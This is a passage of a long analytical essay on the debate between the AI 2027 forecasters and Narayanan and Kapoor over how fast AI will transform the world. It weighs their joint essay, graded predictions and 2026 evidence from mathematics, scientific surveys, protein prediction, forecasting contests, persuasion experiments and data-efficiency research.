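Alexander shows that T has risen. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that T is now close to L, so A can't be much higher than T. They also expect L to rise as information improves, for example through better polls. A rise in T isn't evidence against their claim if L has risen by as much.

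But Alexander's history is stronger evidence than they acknowledge. Superforecasters mostly beat the pundits by thinking more carefully about public information, not by having better data. This suggests that T was well below L in 1980 and that few people realised it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that today's best teams have corrected the pundits' mistakes. That may be true, but the pundits would probably have said something similar about themselves. The remaining disagreement is about how large the gap between T and L is today. Researchers can test this by giving AI and a strong team the same information on the same day and scoring both, as forecasting tournaments have begun to do.

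The two sides would first have to agree on which tools the team can use. In their prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor mention simple tools, but elsewhere they deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. A team that can consult the AI can always copy its answer, so AI could hardly ever beat it by much. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in chess, a person paired with a computer can do little better than defer to it. A takeoff forecast depends on whether the people in such a pair still add anything, because if they don't, a company can go faster without them.

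### The joint essay of November 2025

The two groups did write something together. In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), trying to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they couldn't find any. Carlini had also talked to members of both groups elsewhere, including at the Curve, a conference that Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* describes as a way to get experts from different camps to talk to each other. He wrote a first draft from these conversations, and Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until they all felt it represented their views.

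The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven agreements. These are the main ones about the pace of progress:

- Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology. When AI automates one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so research will speed up but not dramatically.
- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology, because it will be better than people at moving on to new tasks.
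- AI may outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028.
- Even at the end of 2029, AI may not be able to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

Most of the other points of agreement are about policy. For example, both groups think that nobody has worked out how to make AI reliably do what people want, that AI developers should be open about their safety measures, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

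Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but they expect people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful.

The two groups do agree, but less than the list suggests. Several items are only claims that something is possible, which someone who gives it a 10% chance can accept as easily as someone who gives it 70%. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The two groups also accept the same test results but disagree about what they mean. The *AI 2027* team thinks some tests of research engineering are important evidence about how soon AI will automate AI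 research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think a high score is little evidence that AI can do the job.

### Why short-run evidence has settled so little

The two groups expect much the same in the next few years, so most results can provide little evidence for one view over the other. Suppose the fast group puts an 80% chance on some test result and the slow group puts 75% on it. If the result happens, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the fast one about a 52% chance of being right.

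A question on which the probabilities do differ can also end up providing little evidence. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the *AI 2027* team gives strong AGI before 2029 a 35% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 1%. If it arrives by then, someone who considered the two views equally likely should become 97% confident in the fast view. If it doesn't, which both groups think is more likely, that person's confidence should fall only to 40%.

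In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the *AI 2027* team compared its scenario with events so far. Progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on a test of fixing software problems was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

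The team treats a slower pace as a reason to move the dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, two years of progress would take about three, so AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team put this period between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It kept the same causal picture. The scenario's first two years would take twenty only if the pace fell to around 10%.

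Narayanan and Kapoor have no reason to change their minds either. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power, and others were about test scores and company revenue. These mostly measure the growth of AI companies and their models, and Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that growth would be slow. Their view depends on later stages, which the grading barely covers.

The 65% is also rough. The team got it by averaging over categories, and averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as the team's model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as shown in a graph the team had published, which contained an error. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it had dropped some older predictions by then, so the two estimates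 aren't directly comparable. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team's forecasts became later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, but the team came no closer to Narayanan and Kapoor.

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded from the CSET workshop that both sides could explain away contrary evidence. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a lack of general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress see poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. When AI automates a larger share of research tasks, the fast side sees the start of an acceleration, while the slow side thinks AI is doing the easy tasks first and will then get stuck.

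Participants also kept talking past each other because they had different models of automation in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- AI makes research more and more productive until people are no longer involved.
- AI automates more and more of the research, but the improvements are too small to keep progress accelerating, and it levels off.
- Progress can go no faster than the few tasks AI can't do.
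- People keep finding new kinds of work that research needs and AI can't yet do.

In all four, AI does a growing share of the research at first, so a rising share doesn't tell you which model is right.

### A procedure for cruxes that do not match

Double crux stalls when the two people compare their lists of cruxes and find nothing in common. They can then go back a step and work with the causal pictures instead.

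1. **Draw both causal diagrams.** Each diagram has a box for every event and an arrow wherever one event leads to another. Each side should correct the drawing of its own view. When Steve Newman, who co-founded the Golden Gate Institute, reconstructed the slow view in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor read a draft and found several errors.
2. **Separate predictions from choices.** Newman reduced their view to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in control and not neglect safety. Evidence about learning algorithms bears on the prediction but can't show that the choice is a bad one.
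3. **Mark each side's cruxes on both diagrams.** For every arrow, ask each person how their forecast would change if the arrow weren't there. An arrow that appears on only one diagram deserves the most attention.
4. **Define the shared words.** The joint essay does this for "strong AGI". "Human ability" and "diffusion" needed it too. If people can't agree on a definition, they can drop the word and describe what they would observe.
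5. **Look for the earliest point where the predictions part.** Work forward from the present until the two sides expect different things.

The table applies this to the exchange, based on what both groups have published.

| Link | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does a growing share of AI research. | Expected | Expected |
| Once AI does all of it, progress accelerates sharply. | Expected, and a crux | Doubtful, but not much of a crux |
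| A company can build strong AGI without first learning from wide use in the real world. | Expected, and a crux | Rejected, and a crux |
| Strong AGI, if companies deploy it within a decade, changes the world dramatically. | Expected | Accepted |
| Habits, laws and institutions slow the spread of AI that falls short of strong AGI. | Accepted, but not a crux | Expected, and a crux |

The third row is close to a double crux, though neither side began with it. If strong AGI needs years of real-world use, the takeoff the team forecasts can't happen inside AI companies. If it doesn't, Narayanan and Kapoor lose their main reason for thinking strong AGI can't arrive soon.

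Waiting to see whether a company builds strong AGI would take too long, so the two sides need an earlier sign. If a laboratory can produce strong AGI, AI should need less real-world experience to learn unfamiliar work as it takes over more of AI research. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI should still need a lot of that experience for most jobs, even as AI research speeds up. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated. They see this, along with the need to run some experiments one after another, as central to whether AI that can do AI research will be good at much else. Davidson and Reed's dispute led to nearly the same question.

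A reader of the Asterisk essay asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they think it extremely unlikely that AI will be able to handle complicated travel bookings after seeing 10 examples instead of 10,000. This is a good question because we could learn the answer within a few years. Even if AI learned to do this, they might not change their forecast of economic effects, since they regard abilities as necessary but not always sufficient for real-world impact. It would help to also ask how quickly they would then expect travel companies to reorganise.

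The joint essay said its writers were developing such measures together. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on existing tests, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields.

### Whether a middle position makes sense

Many people have looked for a middle position. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining parts of both worldviews risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge", because each is a connected account of cause and effect. They think that if they turn out to be wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

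This is a reasonable warning about averaging conclusions. Suppose someone compromises by expecting strong AGI in 2030 but no large effect on the economy until 2070. Strong AGI can, by definition, learn and adapt as well as the best people, so it would be strange if it took 40 years to become useful, unless governments banned it. Averaging dates causes a similar problem. Someone who gives each worldview a 50% chance has a coherent position, but it isn't a third worldview. They should expect the transformation to come either early or late, and might think a date halfway between is the least likely.

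However, changing one link in the chain can produce a coherent third view. Davidson and Reed both combine automated AI research with a need for real-world data afterwards, and both explain each step. The number of rounds AI needs and the length of each round are also matters of degree, so a view in which AI needs five year-long rounds is coherent too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is easier to separate into parts than their warning suggests. They say their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap so little that a reader can accept one set without the other. They also suggest that *AI as Normal Technology* may already be the middle ground people are looking for, since it compares AI to electricity.

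The *AI 2027* team has moved a little towards the middle. The forecasting model in its mid-2026 update now includes the time needed to retrain AI after each software improvement, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also moved his forecast for automated coding later, partly because the model assumes that progress on data keeps up with progress on algorithms, and he suspects it might not.

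## Evidence on how much real-world experience is needed

AI results in 2026 provided a lot of evidence about how far thinking can replace experience, but much of it fits both the fast and the slow view. For each result, it helps to ask what each side expected, what happened, and what each side can still believe. Mathematics is the simplest place to start, because checking a proof requires no evidence from the outside world.

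### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten more open problems, in fields from coding theory to cryptography. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten solutions took roughly $2,000 of computing at customer prices.

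The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the manuscripts report progress on about 9% of them. Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

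In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but the theorem implies that the permanent can't, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Both companies also supplied versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

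These results do little to show whether Davidson or Reed is right. Davidson expects AI to improve by working on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and Reed's doubts are about fields where AI can't practise. AI companies can let a model practise mathematics as much as they like, so Reed can still say that AI needs practice to get good at things.

The results should matter more to people who doubted the models' reasoning itself. The forecaster Robert de Neufville used to think language models were poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that this is clearly no longer true, because they can now solve important open problems in mathematics.

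At least for problems like these, the results weaken the objections that finding an answer takes too much computing and that reasoning goes wrong without frequent checks. They can't weaken the objection that the existing data doesn't contain the answer, because a theorem already follows from the axioms. Someone who reasoned well enough in 1980 could have proved that VP ≠ VNP, but could not have worked out from axioms whether a new drug damages the liver.

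The 9% success rate would also be a bigger obstacle in fields where ideas take longer to test than in mathematics. The model's failures used little more than computing time, since a proof checker can reject a bad proof almost at once. If AI's ideas for new materials succeeded just as often and each took two months to test, a laboratory would need about 11 tests per success. These would take nearly two years if run one after another, or two months if the laboratory had 11 times the equipment and ran them all at once.

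### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK that gives some idea of what happens when ideas become easier to produce but not to test. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

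Amodei and Reed would have expected this, since both think experience will be the scarce input once AI can think quickly. Yudkowsky also accepts that experiments take time, but he expects better thinking to replace many of them. He can reply that the scientists were using AI far short of superintelligence, and that this AI generates many hypotheses but is not yet good at identifying the true ones.

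A growing backlog of untested ideas is weaker evidence for the slow view than it seems. Suppose a laboratory has 10 ideas a month and tests them all. If AI raises this to 20 ideas and 15 tests, the backlog grows by five ideas a month even though the laboratory runs 50% more experiments. Backlogs can also shrink for different reasons. AI might rule out bad ideas without testing them, which would suggest that experience matters less, or it might speed up the tests, which concerns tractability.

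The value of a backlog also depends on how good the hypotheses are, which the study didn't measure. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that many of them seem worth considering. Nearly half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. If AI mostly adds safe ideas, a long backlog may not be holding back much progress.

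Laboratory work is only part of the new bottleneck. Nearly a quarter of the scientists said they were mainly short of physical experiments or data, and the share was about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Checking AI's output also takes time. Of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking is left with a net saving of five and a quarter hours.

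Checking a result takes more work in some fields than in others, as the slow view predicts. Codreanu points out that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist checking a prediction about what a protein does has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Gamble says that in the physical sciences, checking the model's output "*is* the experiment". The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder.

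The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Saving individual scientists time also may not help their whole field. Riddle (2026), in *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science*, reports research suggesting that fields have gained much less from AI than individual scientists have.

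The number of experiments behind each confirmed discovery would more directly measure how much experience AI needs. As AI improves, this number should fall if thinking is replacing experiments, but stay about the same or rise if AI only produces ideas faster.

### Protein structure prediction

Biology has one famous case in which computing replaced many experiments. Finding a protein's shape used to take months or years of laboratory work. AlphaFold 2 can often predict the shape from the protein's sequence of building blocks. Its developers have released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure that laboratories had measured when AlphaFold 2 was trained.

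Forecasters of both fast and slow progress can cite AlphaFold 2 as evidence, because it used only existing data, but laboratories had spent about fifty years collecting that data. It needed a lot of data about proteins in general, and then very little about each new protein.

This case suggests that experience can become much less important as data accumulates. The first hundred thousand structures were expensive to determine, but they made it unnecessary to determine most of the next hundred million by experiment, at least for people who only needed a good prediction. An AI starting work today wouldn't have to repeat those fifty years. People who forecast fast progress can therefore hope that other fields have already collected enough data for a similar breakthrough.

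However, few fields have data this well suited to the purpose. Biologists had agreed to put protein structures in a shared public database in a standard format. Because proteins share the same building blocks, what AI learns about one also helps with others. Most companies' records of how their managers make decisions have neither advantage.

The field also had an unusually good test. Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP ask entrants to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Developers could therefore check whether their methods worked without running their own experiments. Reed doubts that automated researchers could judge their own progress in most fields. Protein prediction doesn't refute this, because other people's experiments provided the test.

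AlphaFold also shows that solving one problem can still leave the next one to be solved by experiment. Knowing the shape of the protein a drug targets is only an early step towards learning whether the drug will treat a disease safely. Anyone using AlphaFold to argue that AI needs little new experience in medicine would have to show that the later steps have become shorter too.

### Forecasting world events

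We can now begin to check Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams using simple software. AI as Normal Technology argues that forecasting isn't like chess, where a huge amount of computation gives AI a decisive advantage.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. These are the bots' scores relative to the professionals, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

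| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is not statistically distinguishable from a tie, which would be a score of zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in the spring.

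Other comparisons broadly agree. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. The Metaculus Cup is a contest of about fifty questions on subjects such as Nepal's elections and a possible American attack on Iran. In the spring, people took the top two places and AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, a bot led the summer contest with 661 points, ahead of the best human on 621. No AI had won the contest before September, when AI systems finished first and second, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

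Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disagrees. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that AI has not equalled them in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also notes that the available tests use short-term questions. (Both sides have commercial interests here. De Neufville, who thinks AI is now close to the best people, has been working with a company that sells AI forecasts.)

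Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, although *ai is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be. The forecasting prediction was about trained people, especially teams, and AI has only tied with the professional team. The Metaculus Cup ranks individuals, and with only about fifty questions, luck can easily decide who wins.

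But we would also see a tie if AI were still improving and just now passing the human level. The bots closed a gap of 20 points in about a year. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that trained teams are already close to the limit, the bots' score should now stay near zero while AI keeps improving at mathematics. If Alexander is right that the limit is well above the human level, the score should keep rising.

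The summer comparison was too imprecise to show which is happening. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the gap of 0.26 points, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The true lead could have been as much as about 6.5 points for the professionals, or about 6 for the bots. Metaculus would need several more seasons, or many more questions, to detect an advantage of two or three points. Narayanan and Kapoor could help by saying now how large a lead they would consider meaningful.

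### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy before and after talking by text with an AI or a person for around 14 minutes.

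The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than these debaters did.

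In the last experiment, AI and professional fundraisers tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers, whose firm had spent seven years collecting for the charity, raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI has therefore outperformed trained people at persuasion by a wide margin, but not quite at the predicted task of getting people to act against their interests. Agreeing with a policy isn't an action. Donating is, but someone who wants to help children isn't acting against their interests in any important sense by giving away at most £1. A closer test would compare AI with experienced fraudsters at getting people to hand over their savings, but no researcher could ethically run it.

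Even so, the result undermines the reason for the prediction. If people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI shouldn't have beaten world champions so easily. Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that the limit is higher for changing opinions than for persuading people to harm themselves, since people resist more when they have more to lose. That is plausible, but narrower than the claim that human persuaders have little room for improvement.

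The experiments also suggest that AI won mainly by giving people more information (or misinformation) in the time available. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, compared with about 37 at full speed. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive a conversation was than the number of accurate claims. Text conversations seem to give AI an advantage from speed, as chess does, though Narayanan and Kapoor thought chess was unusual in this respect.

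Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

Another of the experiments compared AI with canvassers who argued about policy. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but AI beat them by 5.9 points without ever having worked as a canvasser. This seems to count against Reed's claim that AI can't get good at most things without practice.

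Reed can reasonably reply, though, that models get a lot of practice at sounding convincing, because companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Sounding convincing was also Reed's complaint about Claude's advice on Dominion. The researchers had also told AI to rely on providing information, because earlier experiments on people had found that this worked best. So some of the experience AI needed came from other people's experiments, as it had with proteins.

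### Whether AI has independently discovered new science

In their joint essay in Asterisk in November 2025, both groups expected that AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. A year after the essay, whether this expectation has already failed depends on what counts as science and as independent.

Besides the mathematics, some candidates come from biology. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems that appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and experiments and analyses data. Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, found a possible drug for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many people. Each did in hours what would usually take a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. GPT-5's work with Ginkgo on making proteins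 more cheaply is another candidate.

| Result | What AI did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, August | Found the arguments and put them into Lean | Chose the ten problems and prepared the manuscripts with the model |
| Mathematics, October | Made progress on 372 problems | Supplied about 4,000 problems |
| Cheaper protein production | Designed the mixtures and interpreted the results | Set the goal, prepared materials and improved the DNA template |
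| Treatment for blindness | Proposed the drug and analysed the data | Ran the laboratory experiments |

The expectation had failed by November 2026, more than two years early, if mathematics counts as a science and AI works independently when it solves a problem without help once someone has posed it. A stricter reading would require AI to choose a question about the physical world, arrange the experiments and establish the answer without people. None of the results in the table meets that standard. Robin, for example, found a candidate treatment, but only trials in patients can show whether it works.

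The strict reading seems closer to what the two groups meant. The same sentence in the essay says that people will still do most jobs, which suggests they were thinking of an AI that could replace a scientist. At present, AI mostly assists scientists. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked AI what to investigate when they were exploring what to work on next. But when they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

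Who chose the question matters for whether AI can replace scientists, but it is weak evidence of how much experience AI needs. Whether or not an AI chooses its own questions, it might need as many experiments as people do, or very few. The protein project is more informative because it recorded the number of rounds.

### Results that would change minds

Laboratories could use their growing backlogs of untested hypotheses to measure directly how far thinking can replace experiments. A laboratory would first ask an AI and a group of experts to estimate, from existing data alone, the chance that each hypothesis is true. It would then run the experiments and score both sets of estimates against the results, much as CASP scores predictions of protein structures.

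Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, of which ten are true. Testing them all would take 100 experiments and yield ten discoveries. If the AI could pick out 12 hypotheses that included nine of the true ones, the laboratory could make nine discoveries with 12 experiments. If the AI had to pick 80 to include nine true ones, it would save only 20 experiments. The laboratory would also have to test some of the hypotheses the AI rejected to find out what it had missed.

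The strongest evidence against Reed's argument would be an AI that did this well in many fields, including ones without a large shared database, and for business decisions as well as laboratory experiments. Reed could then no longer say that the information AI needs usually doesn't exist until someone acts in the world. Success in chemistry alone would matter less, because the argument is mainly about jobs and markets.

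The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky's view would be an AI that proves theorems no person could prove but, year after year, predicts the results of experiments no better than human experts do. That would suggest that experts already learn almost everything anyone could from the existing data, and that even a superintelligence would need many more experiments than Yudkowsky expects. It would be weaker evidence against Davidson's view, because Davidson already accepts that AI will need new data for most jobs. The evidence against Davidson's view would be stronger if AI also remained slow to learn from experimental results.

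Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be most clearly contradicted if a team of bots beat professional teams at geopolitical forecasting by a wide margin over several seasons, with the professionals free to use simple software. That result would also suggest that people had been missing much of what they could have inferred from the available information. Alexander should become less confident that AI can far exceed people at such tasks if the bots' scores stay near zero through 2027 and 2028 while AI keeps improving elsewhere.

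## Evidence on how cheaply AI can learn from experience

Davidson accepts that AI will need new experience for most jobs, so the one-year forecast depends on AI getting and using that experience cheaply. That requires AI to learn from little data, apply what it learns on digital tasks to real work, and find better ways of learning than people have found so far. Researchers produced evidence on all three in 2026, and some of it was out of date within months.

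### How large the gap is

In a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion, so a million is near the top of the range.

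*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which appeared shortly before Patel's essay, argues that most of the gap comes from comparing unlike things, since children learn from much more than words. It estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading text collection contains. Patel has a good answer to this: people born blind or deaf receive far less information and are just as intelligent.

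The essay's point about prior knowledge is harder to answer. It describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise things like ladders and monsters. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the disguised version. They seemed to learn the original quickly partly because they already knew most of what it required.

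Davidson and Reed think the lifetime totals matter less than how much more data a trained model needs to learn its next job. One reply to Patel, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, similarly objects that the comparison concerns "the wrong loop". Patel thinks the gap is also large when a trained model learns something new. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of each skill, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

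To see why the size of this second gap matters, suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a job, and an AI company records 1,000 workers for 40 hours a week each.

| AI's need compared with a person's | Hours of recordings | Time to collect them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 1,000 | 1 hour |
| 100 times as much | 100,000 | 2.5 weeks |
| 1,000 times as much | 1 million | 25 weeks |
| 100,000 times as much | 100 million | 48 years |

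So AI could be 100 times worse than people at learning and still learn jobs quickly, if the company gets permission to record and if many short recordings are as useful as one long one. Patel adds that inefficient training can still be worthwhile, because a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. But if the gap between AI and people in learning a new job were as large as the gap in lifetime reading, Davidson's forecast would fail.

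### Whether bigger models would close it

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the human brain has far more connections than any current model has parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Some people therefore expect the gap to close as models grow. Patel tests this idea with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

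L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants fitted to experimental results, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. So in a compute-optimal model, the parameter term (A/N^α) is β/α, or 0.82, times as large as the data term (B/D^β).

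Now give the model unlimited parameters, so that the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss is back where it started. Because the data term shrinks only slowly as D increases, this saves a lot of data:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

A model with unlimited parameters would therefore need about 9 times less data, or about 7 times less with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, and compares this with the brain's 100 trillion connections. A model 20 times larger, which would match the brain's count, would need only about 4.5 times less data.

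The calculation assumes a compute-optimal starting point, which favors Patel's argument. Companies often train smaller models on more data than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has been trained on ten times the recommended data for its size, unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 29. At 100 times the recommended data, the factor would be about 140, still far short of a million.

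However, the formula only describes how an untrained model learns to predict text that it mostly sees once. It doesn't cover what a trained model can learn within a conversation, such as how to use unfamiliar software after reading the manual. A new training method could also change the formula's constants. For example, *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes training very large networks in an unusual way that might make them learn as efficiently as people.

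Language models were already better than people at predicting the next word in 2022, so no person has ever reached the loss of a leading model, with 200 million words or any other number. People are good at something the formula doesn't measure, so the millionfold gap isn't really a distance along its curve. Patel's calculation is a strong argument against closing the gap just by making today's models bigger, but it gives little evidence about how hard it would be to find a better method.

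### Paying for data with computing

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that familiar methods will close most of the remaining gap. In one such method, a model learns to simulate its surroundings and then practises inside the simulation. EfficientZero V2 used this method to learn Atari games from about two hours of play each. It beat the human score on 15 of 26 games, but did very badly on some that require long exploration.

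Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, objects to counting only the real games. AlphaZero played 40 million practice games, and Byrnes would consider that number important even if only 100 of them had been real and the program had simulated the rest internally. His objection seems right for comparing AI with brains, but only the 100 real games would matter for estimating how long companies must spend collecting data.

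But imagined practice still uses computing, and the essay concludes that most ways of learning from less data do too. This complicates Davidson's forecast, which sets aside computing shortages and expects an explosion on roughly fixed hardware. If AI can learn a job from 100 hours of recordings only by thinking about each hour for a very long time, then learning thousands of jobs would take up chips that AI research also needs. Davidson's forecast may therefore need learning methods that reduce both data and computing. The essay gives one example, in which brief training on synthetic patterns made later language training about 1.5 times faster, but such savings are small compared with the gap.

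### Learning a game from ten attempts

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes an earlier exchange with Patel in which Kokotajlo wrote that their only serious disagreement was about when AI would learn on the job as people do. Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and Patel gave it 50% by 2032.

Epoch AI tests a simple form of learning from experience with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have memorised. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times and can keep notes between games. Its score is the number of objectives it achieves in the better of its last two games, out of 21. Each game takes an experienced person two to four hours. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that when the test came out in July 2026, scores stayed roughly flat however much the models played.

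That changed quickly. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the newest models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, improve almost as much as people do.

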